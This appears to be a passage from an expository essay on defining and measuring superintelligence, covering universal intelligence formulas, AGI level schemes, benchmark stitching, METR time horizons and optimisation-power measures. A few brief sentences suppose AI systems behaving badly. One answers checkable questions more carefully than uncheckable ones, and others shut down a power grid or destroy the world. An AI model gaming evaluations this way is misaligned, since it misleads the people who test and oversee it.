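We could avoid counting by insisting on "all", but then a single odd weakness would disqualify an otherwise overwhelming system. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some advantages as long as AI has a different architecture from ours. If so, AI might transform the world without ever meeting the strictest definition, and anyone waiting for AI to meet it before acting would never act. Their forecast may be wrong, since developers have a strong incentive to fix the weaknesses that customers notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would rather abandon the whole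 sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence.

### The case for specialisation

A related objection is to the word "general". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a colleague, 2026) argues that human intelligence isn't general, and that we think it is only because we can't see our own blind spots. Its main example is Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player in history. Ordinary computers can play far better than he does, so the paper concludes that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is good only by human standards.

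They think AI should specialise too. A system that divided limited energy among unlimited tasks would have almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on fewer tasks should do better at them.

This is a good argument against aiming for a system that can do everything. It is weaker against a system that only has to beat people at what people do, because those tasks are limited in number and have a lot in common. Google DeepMind's definition also leaves room for specialisation, because it allows a superintelligence to be a collective. A thousand specialised models, plus one that sends each problem to the right specialist, might together outperform the 20,000 experts.

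Goldfeder and colleagues say that a useful definition must describe something feasible, be internally consistent, and let us measure progress. They reject OpenAI's definition of AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, because testing for it would take an ever-growing set of tasks. They instead propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we do, and can also do useful things that we can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks.

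The proposal doesn't seem much easier to test. Somebody still has to choose the new tasks and decide which are important, and the proposal sets no minimum learning speed. It does have the advantage that a developer can't pass the test by training the system in advance on a fixed list of tasks.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have defended the generality of the human brain, saying it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited memory, time and attention. The two sides partly disagree about how many resources to allow, which most one-sentence definitions of superintelligence don't specify.

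Goldfeder and colleagues argue that definitions matter a great deal when a whole field is choosing its goal, though they expect some readers to dismiss the issue as semantics. Researchers who believe that human intelligence is general may try only to imitate it, and so neglect useful tasks that no human can do.

### Better equipped or more intelligent?

Some critics accept that AI may come to outperform us at almost everything but deny that it would be more intelligent. In their view, it would think faster, remember more and share knowledge instantly between copies, but its thinking would be of the same basic kind as ours.

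Chalmers's stipulation about speed gives them some support. Genewein and colleagues list much the same advantages but see them as a possible route to superintelligence. Millions of human-level AIs might together outperform any human organisation, even if none was a genius.

If we define superintelligence by performance, the disagreement over whether fast but ordinary thinking counts is mostly about a word. Suppose a system does 10,000 hours of ordinary thinking in one afternoon and finds a way to shut down a power grid. Learning that it had no deep insight would not help the engineers who have to stop it.

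The critics also make the empirical claim that better equipment can't give AI a new kind of understanding. Genewein and colleagues discuss a similar possibility, the "abstraction barrier". An AI that learns mainly from human writing may be able to recombine human concepts but not discover fundamentally new ones. They think it highly improbable that a modern model would work out general relativity if it were trained on as much text as today's models, but only with the science known before Newton. If the barrier is real, running more copies might solve a great many problems and still not produce the next equivalent of calculus. Even then, they say, a large enough collective of AIs might qualify as an ASI.

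Some critics add that people could understand anything an AI produced if they had enough time, since an expert can explain any subject to a motivated learner. Even if this is correct, nobody can use an explanation that takes 200 years to follow to check a decision due within days.

### When blurred edges matter

We can still use the word "superintelligence", as we use "tall", because some cases are clear. An AI that beat the 2010 experts at every problem anyone could think of, within a day and for a few dollars, would be a superintelligence by almost any of these definitions. We can ask whether people could control such a system, or how it would affect wages, without settling the borderline cases. Genewein and colleagues use the word in roughly this way.

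It is much harder to say whether a superintelligence exists yet. Most vague words cause little trouble because nothing important depends on the borderline cases. For perhaps ten years, we could call someone either young or middle-aged, and nobody needs to know exactly when middle age began. But if AI stays as uneven as Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect, it could be a borderline case for a long time, and governments may have to decide during that time whether to restrict it. The few AI researchers in the Cybernews survey who said that a superintelligence already exists may disagree with some of their colleagues only about what the word means.

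In such cases, describing what a system can do is more useful than arguing about its label. A minister who hears that our imagined system is "not a superintelligence" may conclude that she can wait. She would probably think differently if she heard that it is far better than every human at 70 of 100 kinds of task and worse than an average adult at only four.

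## Measures of superhuman ability

Before we can claim that a system beats every human at 70 kinds of task, we have to measure how good it is. We mark most tests against what experts already know, so we learn little from them about ability beyond the experts' own. One formula for intelligence doesn't stop at human level, but nobody can calculate it. Researchers can calculate other measures, but most become unreliable at about the point where we would need them.

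### A formula for intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter formalized the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

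An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, a rule that gives its next action, or the probability of each action, after any history of observations and rewards.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
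- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter based this on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, we continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

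Suppose that there are only three environments and two agents. One agent is a simple learner that repeats whatever has earned rewards, and the other is a chess program. (A real program for chess would be much longer than 6 bits.)

| Environment | K | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pressing the same button | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Alternate between two buttons | 3 | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
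| Play chess | 6 | 1/64 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores 0.9/4 + 0.8/8 + 0 = 0.325. The chess program scores 0.2/4 + 0.2/8 + 1/64, or about 0.091, because even perfect chess adds only 1/64. Legg and Hutter similarly rate Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, as less intelligent on their measure than a basic agent that just keeps a table of which actions brought rewards.

A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. It considers every environment it might be in, gives more weight to the simpler ones that fit what it has seen, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. The scale therefore extends far beyond anything we could build. But nobody knows where people are on it, so we couldn't tell from an AI's score whether it was superhuman. Legg and Hutter suggest that a human might not score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms, since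 much of the brain is specialised for handling information from our own senses.

### Why nobody can calculate the score

There are infinitely many environments, but the more serious obstacle is calculating K, the length of the shortest program that produces a given environment. If we find a 300-bit program that produces an environment, we know that K is at most 300. To prove that K is exactly 300, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of these will still be running after a year, and there is no general method for telling whether they will eventually produce the environment, so we may never know whether K is less than 300.

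Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test, but they developed a prototype and tried it on several artificial agents.

Legg and Hutter argue that a definition of intelligence doesn't have to be a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. If we defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of statistical tests, somebody could construct a completely regular sequence that passed them all. They think it is better to define randomness properly and accept that our tests for it are imperfect. This is a reasonable defence, because AI developers could similarly build a system that passes a fixed set of exam questions without being intelligent. But the defence only works if the definition itself is sound, and the choice of reference machine gives us a reason to doubt that.

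### How the reference machine can reorder agents

Suppose we switch to a reference machine with the rules of chess built in. On this machine, chess needs only 1 bit, the same-button environment needs 4 and the alternating one needs 5. The learner's score falls to 0.081 and the chess program's rises to 0.519, although both agents behave as before.

Legg and Hutter had pointed out that switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine simulate the other. A difference of 20 bits hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a very long string. But the weights in the formula are powers of two, so 20 extra bits make an environment's weight about a million times smaller.

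Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of machine. They describe an environment in which the agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", with none. If this environment gets 99.9 per cent of the weight, every agent that happens to choose heaven scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001. By choosing the machine, we can put a version of AIXI designed for a different machine close to the bottom, and any agent that a computer could run close to the top, even one that does nothing.

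These machines are obviously rigged, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural one. If we required the machine to be easy to imitate on some standard machine, we would still have to choose the standard machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as its rivals in every environment and better in some, so we can't avoid the weights by looking for such an agent. For any two agents that behave differently, there is a computable environment that rewards the first for what it does and punishes the second. A system could still beat every human at every task in a list of human tasks.

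*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decision-making in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights. Preferring simple explanations may be sensible when we make predictions, but it doesn't follow that success in a simple environment should count for more when we judge an agent's ability. People hiring a surgeon, for example, would probably give less weight to success in simple operations.

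### Comparing AI with percentiles of people

Practical measures begin with tasks that people care about. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, classifies systems by their performance and generality. At the top of its scale for general systems is artificial superintelligence, which outperforms all humans. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scheme, in which the next levels down are systems that reach at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and then the 90th. Some narrow systems are also superhuman, including AlphaFold and the chess program Stockfish.

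The scheme follows six principles, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists in its summary. One is to judge "capabilities, not processes", so it doesn't matter whether a system is conscious or works like a brain. Another is to judge potential rather than deployment, so a system can reach a level even if nobody uses it. These two principles make the definition performance-based, since they exclude both how a system is built and how it affects the world.

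Ignoring processes avoids arguments about whether a machine "really" understands anything. But knowing about a process can help us decide how far to trust a test result. If we find out that a system scored 95 per cent in a law exam by memorising old answers, we will expect less of it in next year's exam. As *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) points out, Morris and colleagues accept that processes may matter to future definitions if research into the inner workings of AI systems makes them measurable.

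Higher percentiles are harder to establish. Suppose we choose skilled adults at random and the system beats all of them. To be 95 per cent confident that it beats at least 90 per cent of skilled adults, we need to test it against 29 people. To be equally confident that it beats at least 99 per cent, we need 299. No sample is large enough to show that it beats every skilled adult, because the one person who could win might not be in it. In chess we can find the best players through tournaments, but tasks such as planning a hospital's budget have no comparable contests.

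The top level also has no upper limit. A system slightly better than the best human at everything and one a million times better both outperform 100 per cent of humans, so they get the same rating.

The scheme's measure of generality is even coarser. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the scheme for treating systems as either narrow or general, and proposed five levels of generality instead. Our imagined system, far better than every human at 70 of 100 kinds of task, fits neither the narrow nor the general category well.

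### An exam for the whole mind

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological theory that divides human intelligence into broad abilities according to how people's results on different tests correlate. The score covers ten abilities, worth 10 per cent each, and 100 per cent means AGI.

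| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

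These results are for models from 2023 and 2025, and AI has improved a lot since then. But the table shows the method's main strength, which is that we can see where a system is weak. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also credits the method for fixing the ten abilities in advance, which stops developers from redefining AGI around whatever their system does well. It rates the treatment of independence less highly, because the definition doesn't specify whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it.

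Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights would be reasonable. The choice of weights can change a score considerably. GPT-5's score would rise from 57 to 74 per cent if we doubled the weight of reading and mathematics and dropped memory storage and speed, and would fall to 40 per cent if we swapped the two pairs.

They also warn that a system could score 90 per cent with no ability to store long-term memories, and would then be like a person with amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing all ten results. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the simple average and proposes a measure that accounts for how even the abilities are. One way to penalise unevenness is to multiply the ten results together and take the tenth root. GPT-5 would then score zero, because it scored zero for memory storage. That seems too harsh for a system that so many people find useful, though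 its simple average of 57 per cent may be too generous, since it can't remember what it learned yesterday.

Hendrycks and colleagues partly depart from the principle of judging capabilities rather than processes. An assistant that rereads a customer's entire correspondence before each reply would seem, judging only by its replies, to remember the customer. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which one ability, here a huge working memory, masks the lack of another. They expect such workarounds to fail on work that requires weeks of accumulated experience. If they are right, a long enough performance test would also reveal the weakness, without any need to look inside the system.

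Hendrycks and colleagues' scale stops at 100 per cent, which is the main problem with using it to measure superintelligence. A system that could prove theorems beyond any living mathematician would score 10 per cent for mathematics, the maximum, which GPT-5 has already scored. They include superintelligence in a list of related concepts but define it only in words, using Bostrom's 2014 definition.

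### Rating the questions instead

We learn more from a test result if we know what the questions demanded. Someone who scores 80 per cent in a primary-school exam and then 20 per cent in a university exam hasn't become less able. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, introduces a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels) that applies this idea to AI.

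A language model follows written instructions to rate each question on 18 scales, such as how much subject knowledge or logical reasoning it requires. Level 0 means that the question doesn't require the ability, and level 5 or above means that it requires a great deal. The researchers then calculate how often the AI being tested succeeds at each level, and define its ability on a scale as the level at which it has an even chance of success.

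Suppose a model has an ability of 3.5 in mathematics and 2 in keeping track of many details. We can predict that it will probably answer a short level 3 mathematics question correctly and probably fail one that also requires keeping track of details at level 4. Replacing half of the questions with harder ones would lower the model's percentage score, but its ability scores would stay about the same.

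This suits the uneven profile that Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect of AI, because it doesn't reduce everything to one number. The scales also don't have to stop at human level, since we could define levels 6, 7 and 8. But we would need questions at those levels, a reliable way to rate them, and correct answers to mark against. If a system answers everything up to level 5, we learn only that its ability is above level 5.

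### A scale with a formula for "far better"

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) ranks AI systems from level 0 (simple scripted automation) to level 5 (superintelligence), much as the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by how much energy they use. Level 5 has requirements for self-improvement and cost, among others, but the central one is a comparison with teams of experts on many families of tasks.

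For each family, Chojecki calculates a standardised margin

m = (q_A − q_H) / (s / √n),

where q_A is the AI's average quality score, q_H is the experts' average, n is the number of tasks, and s is the standard deviation of the difference between them from task to task. The AI counts as superhuman in a family if m reaches a threshold, for which Chojecki suggests 2. Its coverage is the proportion of families in which it does this:

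Γ = (families with m ≥ 2) / (all families).

A superintelligence needs coverage of at least 0.95. This is more precise than "greatly exceeds" and "virtually all", but the formula for the margin has a serious flaw. Its denominator, s/√n, is a standard error, which shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Suppose the AI leads the experts by 1 point out of 100 on average, and the standard deviation is 10. On 100 tasks, the standard error is 1, so the margin is 1 and the AI fails. On 400 tasks, the standard error is 0.5 and the margin is 2, so the same AI with the same lead counts as superhuman. On 10,000 tasks, its margin is 10.

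The margin measures how sure we can be that there is any lead. With 400 tasks, we can be fairly confident that the true lead is between 0 and 2 points, and so that the AI is not *far* better than the experts. If Chojecki divided by the standard deviation, the result would be 0.1 regardless of the number of tasks. He could also set a minimum lead, such as 10 points, and require enough tasks to be confident that the AI exceeds it.

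A minimum lead could still be impossible to reach, because quality scores only run from 0 to 1. If experts average 0.95 on a family of tasks, nothing can beat them by more than 0.05. In noughts and crosses, where both sides play perfectly, the lead and the standard deviation are both zero, so the margin (the lead divided by the standard deviation) is undefined.

Chojecki is also inconsistent about how many families the system must win. His condition for superintelligence requires a coverage of 0.95 and a sufficient margin in every family, which would make the coverage 1. But in his proof that a less advanced system can eventually reach level 5, he treats 95 per cent of families as enough. With 20 families, it is therefore unclear whether a single weakness disqualifies a system, and "virtually all" causes the same difficulty in the verbal definitions.

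Nobody has yet placed a real system on this scale. Chojecki describes the kinds of tasks a test should include but leaves the test itself to future work, and his example results use invented numbers.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, the organisation behind the time horizons that forecasters were predicting in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, measures difficulty in hours. Skilled people carry out a set of mostly software tasks, and METR records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve for each model to show how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

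chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time that a person needs and b is how steeply success falls. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is h, because a task with t = h gives it an even chance. Suppose that a model has a horizon of four hours and b is 1. Its chance on a one-hour task is 1/(1 + 1/4), or 80 per cent, so its *80 per cent* time horizon is one hour. A horizon of four hours doesn't mean that the model works for four hours, since it may finish in ten minutes.

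In its January 2026 post *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR gave GPT-5 a 50 per cent time horizon of 214 minutes. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. By May, METR had estimated a horizon of "at least" 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In June, it published three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol but did not regard them as robust.

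Suppose, as a simplified example, that a set of tests has ten tasks of 16 hours each and nothing longer, and a model completes eight of them. If b is 1, the best estimate of its horizon is 64 hours, since it would then have an 80 per cent chance on a 16-hour task. But eight successes out of ten are reasonably compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent, so the horizon could be as short as 13 hours or as long as 600. If the model completes all ten, the results put no upper limit on its horizon. Adding more tasks of the same length would help a little, but METR needs longer ones, and it has to pay people to spend weeks on them.

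The time horizon also doesn't compare a model's success rate with people's. If a model completes half of the tasks that take people 16 hours, people might complete more or fewer than half of them. A task that no human can do has no human completion time, so it can't be placed on the scale. Time horizons are well suited to measuring how much human work AI could take over, but they can't show how far its abilities exceed ours.

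### Stitching benchmarks together

The research group Epoch AI faces a related problem, which is that benchmarks wear out. A test that was too hard for every model in 2023 may be too easy for every model in 2026, so no single test covers the whole period. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests by assuming that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Epoch AI estimates all of these numbers together, choosing the values that best fit the known scores. Two models needn't have taken the same test. If model X and model Y both took an old test, and model Y and model Z both took a newer one, we can compare X with Z through Y. Genewein and colleagues consider this "benchmark stitching" a sound basis for projecting AI's abilities into the future.

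Epoch AI's ability scale puts GPT-4 at about 126 and GPT-5 at 150. Its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra puts that model at 167. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, so 167 doesn't mean 11 per cent more ability than 150. Equal differences in score have a meaning only within the formula that relates ability to expected benchmark results. For example, on a benchmark where each 10-point gain in ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by four, a model with an expected score of 20 per cent will rise to 50 per cent after one such gain and to 80 per cent after two.

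By the same formula, a model whose ability is 30 points above that benchmark's difficulty should score 98.5 per cent on it, and one 40 points above should score 99.6. Near the ceiling, ten points of ability change the score by only about one percentage point. If the answer key is wrong for 2 per cent of the questions, the errors will hide that difference. Epoch AI can therefore place the best models accurately only if somebody keeps producing harder tests.

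The index also doesn't mark the level of the best humans, so a model's score doesn't show whether the model is superhuman. Epoch AI could estimate experts' abilities by giving them the same benchmarks, but a mathematician and a historian would do well on different ones. A single number describes AI models fairly well only as long as models that are good at one benchmark tend to be good at the others.

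### Scoring answers that no human can check

All of these practical measures depend on someone knowing whether an answer is right, which doesn't always require knowing how to find it. A computer can take years to find the two prime factors of a large number, but anyone with a calculator can check them by multiplying. Superhuman ability is fairly easy to measure wherever checking is this much easier than solving.

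Mathematics is the best example. Genewein and colleagues mention a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by AI, many of them formalised in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI released 722 such manuscripts in October 2026 and, according to The Next Web, warned that the results it had not formalised could contain errors. After Lean accepts a proof, a person still has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant, but reading a statement of a few lines is usually much easier than reading a 200-page proof.

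In other fields we can check an answer by trying it. Engineers can build a chip that an AI designed and time it, without understanding why the design is fast. Biologists can compare a predicted protein shape with the real one. Testing may be slow and expensive, and it doesn't help when the answer is a plan that we can try only once.

Competition between systems can also measure ability beyond human level. The best chess programs beat every human almost every time, so finding out which program is better now requires games between the programs. Under the Elo system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent against them. A series of programs, each of which beats the one before, can therefore extend the scale as far as the programs improve. But this only works where the rules determine who has won. Comparing two systems' proposals for reforming the tax code,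 for example, would require a judge.

When people judge answers they can't check, they may favour the more persuasive ones. Suppose a panel of economists prefers system A's tax reform proposals to system B's in 70 per cent of cases. This could mean that A is better at economics, or that it is better at persuading economists. The panel could reduce the problem by breaking long arguments into steps small enough to check, though some arguments may not divide that way.

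We can also look for contradictions in a system's answers. If it gives a 70 per cent chance that a treaty will collapse by 2030 and a 60 per cent chance that it will collapse by 2035, at least one of the numbers is wrong, and we can tell without knowing anything about the treaty. This method is better at exposing errors than at establishing ability, because a consistent system can still be wrong about everything.

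An examiner could instead test the system on questions whose answers we know and assume it does equally well on the rest. But, as with the Sudoku program, performance on easier questions is weak evidence of performance on the harder ones that interest us most. An AI that can tell which questions we can check might also answer those more carefully than the others.

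## Definitions and measures of optimisation power

Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power scores what actually happened, so it doesn't require test questions or someone to mark the answers. This would be very useful for judging a system that we can't examine properly. But to calculate the score, we have to know what else could have happened, how likely it was, and what the system was trying to achieve. Since 2008, several people have looked for a version that is easier to apply.

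### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

For a given order of preference, the formula is

optimisation power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved).

Suppose a room can be in 1,024 arrangements, all equally likely if nobody tidies it, and its owner considers four of them perfectly tidy. If a robot leaves the room in one of those four, the share of arrangements at least that tidy is 4/1,024, or 1/256, so the robot scores 8 bits.

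Another observer ignores the order of the books on the floor. She merges the 1,020 untidy arrangements into 60 and treats all 64 of her outcomes as equally likely. The share of tidy outcomes is now 4/64, or 1/16, so the robot scores 4 bits for the same work.

To avoid this, we can weight the outcomes instead of counting them. mattmacdermott uses a "default distribution", the probability each outcome would have if we took no action. When we merge arrangements, we add up their probabilities, so the tidy ones have a total probability of 1/256 under either description. However, the score now depends on the default. If a cleaner comes every other day, the room might be tidy half the time anyway, and the robot would score only 1 bit.

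It is often hard to say what would happen by default. We can't remove natural selection and watch how animals turn out, the way we can leave a robot in its box. Even with the robot, we would have to leave the study alone about 2,560 times to find it tidy ten times by chance. A score of 20 bits corresponds to about one chance in a million, so we would need about ten million trials to see ten successes. For higher scores we have to rely on a theory of what would otherwise have happened. In an earlier post, *Optimization*, Yudkowsky applies the idea to a Toyota Corolla of roughly 10²⁹ atoms, but nobody could say what share of the arrangements of those atoms are cars.

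### Whose preferences?

We can ask the owner of the study what she likes, but we may have to infer an AI's ranking of outcomes from its behaviour if its goals emerged during training. Almost any behaviour is ideal under some ranking. For example, if 30 coin flips produce a random-looking sequence, someone could claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence and credit that mind with 30 bits of optimisation power.

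*Measuring Optimization Power* counts the bits needed to describe a supposed preference. We should assume a mind is at work only if stating what it wants, and how powerful it is, shortens our whole description of events. If we see 30 coin flips and suppose that a mind wanted that exact sequence, stating the preference takes 30 bits, as many as stating the flips themselves, so we save nothing. Stating that a thermostat keeps the room near 20 degrees might take 25 bits, but it then saves 3 bits on each temperature reading, because we already know roughly what the reading will be. After nine readings we have saved 27 bits, which is 2 more than we used to state the preference.

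Some processes follow no consistent ranking. *Optimization* gives an example from evolution, where one version of a gene can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. Yudkowsky doesn't count such a cycle as optimisation.

A high score also isn't always evidence that something was optimising. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* supposes we know that any optimiser present would score at least 100 bits. A score of ten bits would then be evidence against an optimiser, even though chance produces a result that good only once in 1,024 times. We also need to know how well an optimiser would have done to draw a conclusion from the score.

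### The button problem

The score depends only on the outcome, not on how it came about. A commenter on mattmacdermott's post imagines two adjacent buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more bits, although both are equally easy to press. Scores for independent tasks also add up, so a robot that scores 8 bits for tidying one study scores 800 for tidying 100, without being any better at tidying.

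Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", rather than as these bits alone. In *Optimization* he suggests dividing the bits by the resources used. He objects to a senior AI researcher's proposal to measure a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth, on the grounds that these are inputs. On this view, observable features such as computing power belong in the calculation, but a system that needs more of them for the same result is less intelligent.

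Dividing optimisation power by the resources used lowers the score of a program that finds the best answer by trying every possibility, because that search takes so much computing. But it makes the button problem worse. Pressing a button takes almost no effort, so we would be dividing an enormous number by a tiny one. We could include the resources that went into designing and building the button, which would credit its engineers for their part, but then we would need the history of every tool that a system uses.

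There is also a case for ignoring skill, because an AI that destroyed the world by pressing a button would do the same harm even if anyone could have pressed it. The original score may therefore be useful for judging how dangerous a system is in its present position. Predicting what it would do elsewhere requires a measure that separates the system from its circumstances.

### Comparing a system with random behaviour

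Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment, has proposed comparing ways of behaving instead of outcomes. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. We draw policies at random and find out how many would serve the goal at least as well, on average, as the agent does:

score = −log₂(probability that a random policy does at least as well).

If a random policy presses the better button half of the time, pressing it scores 1 bit, no matter how good the result is. If the button works only for someone who enters the right four-digit code at the first attempt, about one random policy in 10,000 succeeds, and the score is about 13 bits. Yudkowsky had mentioned the similar idea of counting the plans whose expected value is at least as high as that of the chosen plan. He warned that we will underestimate a mind that predicts the world better than we do, because we judge its plans by our own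 predictions. We could detect this if its plans kept turning out better than we expected.

Kosoy makes simple policies more likely than complicated ones when drawing random policies, and she subtracts the length of the shortest description of the goal from the score. Without the subtraction, we could give any behaviour a high score by inventing a goal that only this behaviour serves, as with the coin flips. But as with Legg-Hutter intelligence, description lengths depend on the chosen language, and nobody can calculate the shortest ones in general.

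Researchers could estimate an agent's optimisation power in a small simulated world. They would choose a goal and a range of environments, generate 100,000 random policies, and count how many did at least as well as the agent. With that many policies, they could measure up to about 17 bits. A high score would predict that the agent will do well in new environments from the same range, but it would not predict how well the agent will do in a different kind of environment.

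### Reaching the same result from many starting points

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting states, even if it is disturbed along the way. For example, a program might find the square root of 2 by making a guess and repeatedly correcting it. If we overwrite the guess with another positive number halfway through, the program still ends up near 1.414.

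If someone presses the button only because it happens to be under her hand, we could prevent the result by moving the button ten centimetres to the left. If she would look for the button and press it wherever we put it, then under this definition she and the button are part of an optimising system.

To apply Flint's definition, we start the system in many states, disturb it, and record where it ends up. We can find the target from these observations without knowing what anyone wants, which makes the definition easier to test than most definitions of optimisation. It also fits the cases in which talking about goals is most useful. Yudkowsky points out in *Optimization* that an opponent of the chess computer Deep Blue can predict that it will win much more easily than they can predict its moves.

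We have to choose which disturbances to test, and we can use the definition to predict behaviour in new settings only to the extent that they resemble the ones we tested. The square-root program recovers from a changed guess but probably not from a changed line of code. If a robot has tidied 500 studies while children moved the furniture, we can expect it to cope with the next child, but we have learned little about how it would cope with a flood.

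Flint's definition is also broad enough to include a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, though nobody would call the ball intelligent. Flint therefore also considers how easy it is to give a system a new target. We can make the program find the square root of 3 by changing one number, but we would have to reshape the bowl to make the ball settle somewhere else.

### Taking account of how much better an outcome is

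Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so the second-best of three equally likely outcomes scores 0.58 bits whether it is nearly perfect or nearly worthless. mattmacdermott thinks the second-best outcome should score more when it is nearly as good as the best, and tried to do this with utilities, numbers that represent how good each outcome is.

The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as with temperature, so a sensible score shouldn't change if we double every utility or add 100 to all of them. mattmacdermott therefore considered measuring how much each outcome's utility exceeds that of the worst outcome. The share in Yudkowsky's formula then becomes the share of this extra utility, weighted by default probability, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved.

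This doesn't work even for three outcomes. The worst outcome has no extra utility, so all of the extra utility comes from the other two, and the second-best outcome always scores zero. The score also depends on things that can't happen. If the three outcomes have utilities of 0, 9 and 10, achieving the best scores 0.93 bits. If we add an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000, the same achievement scores 1.58 bits. (mattmacdermott rejects the measure for this kind of sensitivity, but expected the addition to lower the score. With a very bad impossible outcome, the score in fact approaches Yudkowsky's.)

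Another approach is to list the conditions that a good measure of optimisation power should meet. For example, it should change smoothly, be zero when expected utility stays the same, rise whenever expected utility rises, and be the average of the scores of the individual outcomes. However, any measure that meets all the conditions is just expected utility with a particular choice of zero and unit, so it would add nothing new.

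Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the condition about averages and measuring the smallest change to the default probabilities that would give an equally good expected result. Suppose a room would be tidy half of the time by default, and a robot raises this to 90 per cent. Using a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, the robot scores 0.74 bits. Repainting the walls as well would not raise its score, because that changes the world without making the room tidier. But a robot that always succeeded would have an infinite score, even though the room would have been tidy half of the time without it. No number of trials could establish such a score, because the robot might fail the next one.

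### Using a goal to predict behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which avoids the problem of arbitrary units. MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's choices if we assume it has a particular goal.

For a single decision, we imagine a chooser that is as random as possible for its level of success. It picks option a with probability proportional to e^(βU(a)), where U(a) is the option's utility and β is how strongly the chooser favours options with higher utility. If β is zero, every option is equally likely. We then find the β that best predicts the real system's choices, and compare the accuracy of those predictions with that of treating every option as equally likely. Doubling every utility doesn't change the result, because the best-fitting β halves.

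Suppose a mouse chooses between two passages, only one of which leads to cheese, and picks the right one 90 per cent of the time. The best-fitting chooser also finds the cheese 90 per cent of the time, and the mouse scores 0.53 bits per choice. It would score 1 bit if it always found the cheese and zero if it found the cheese half the time.

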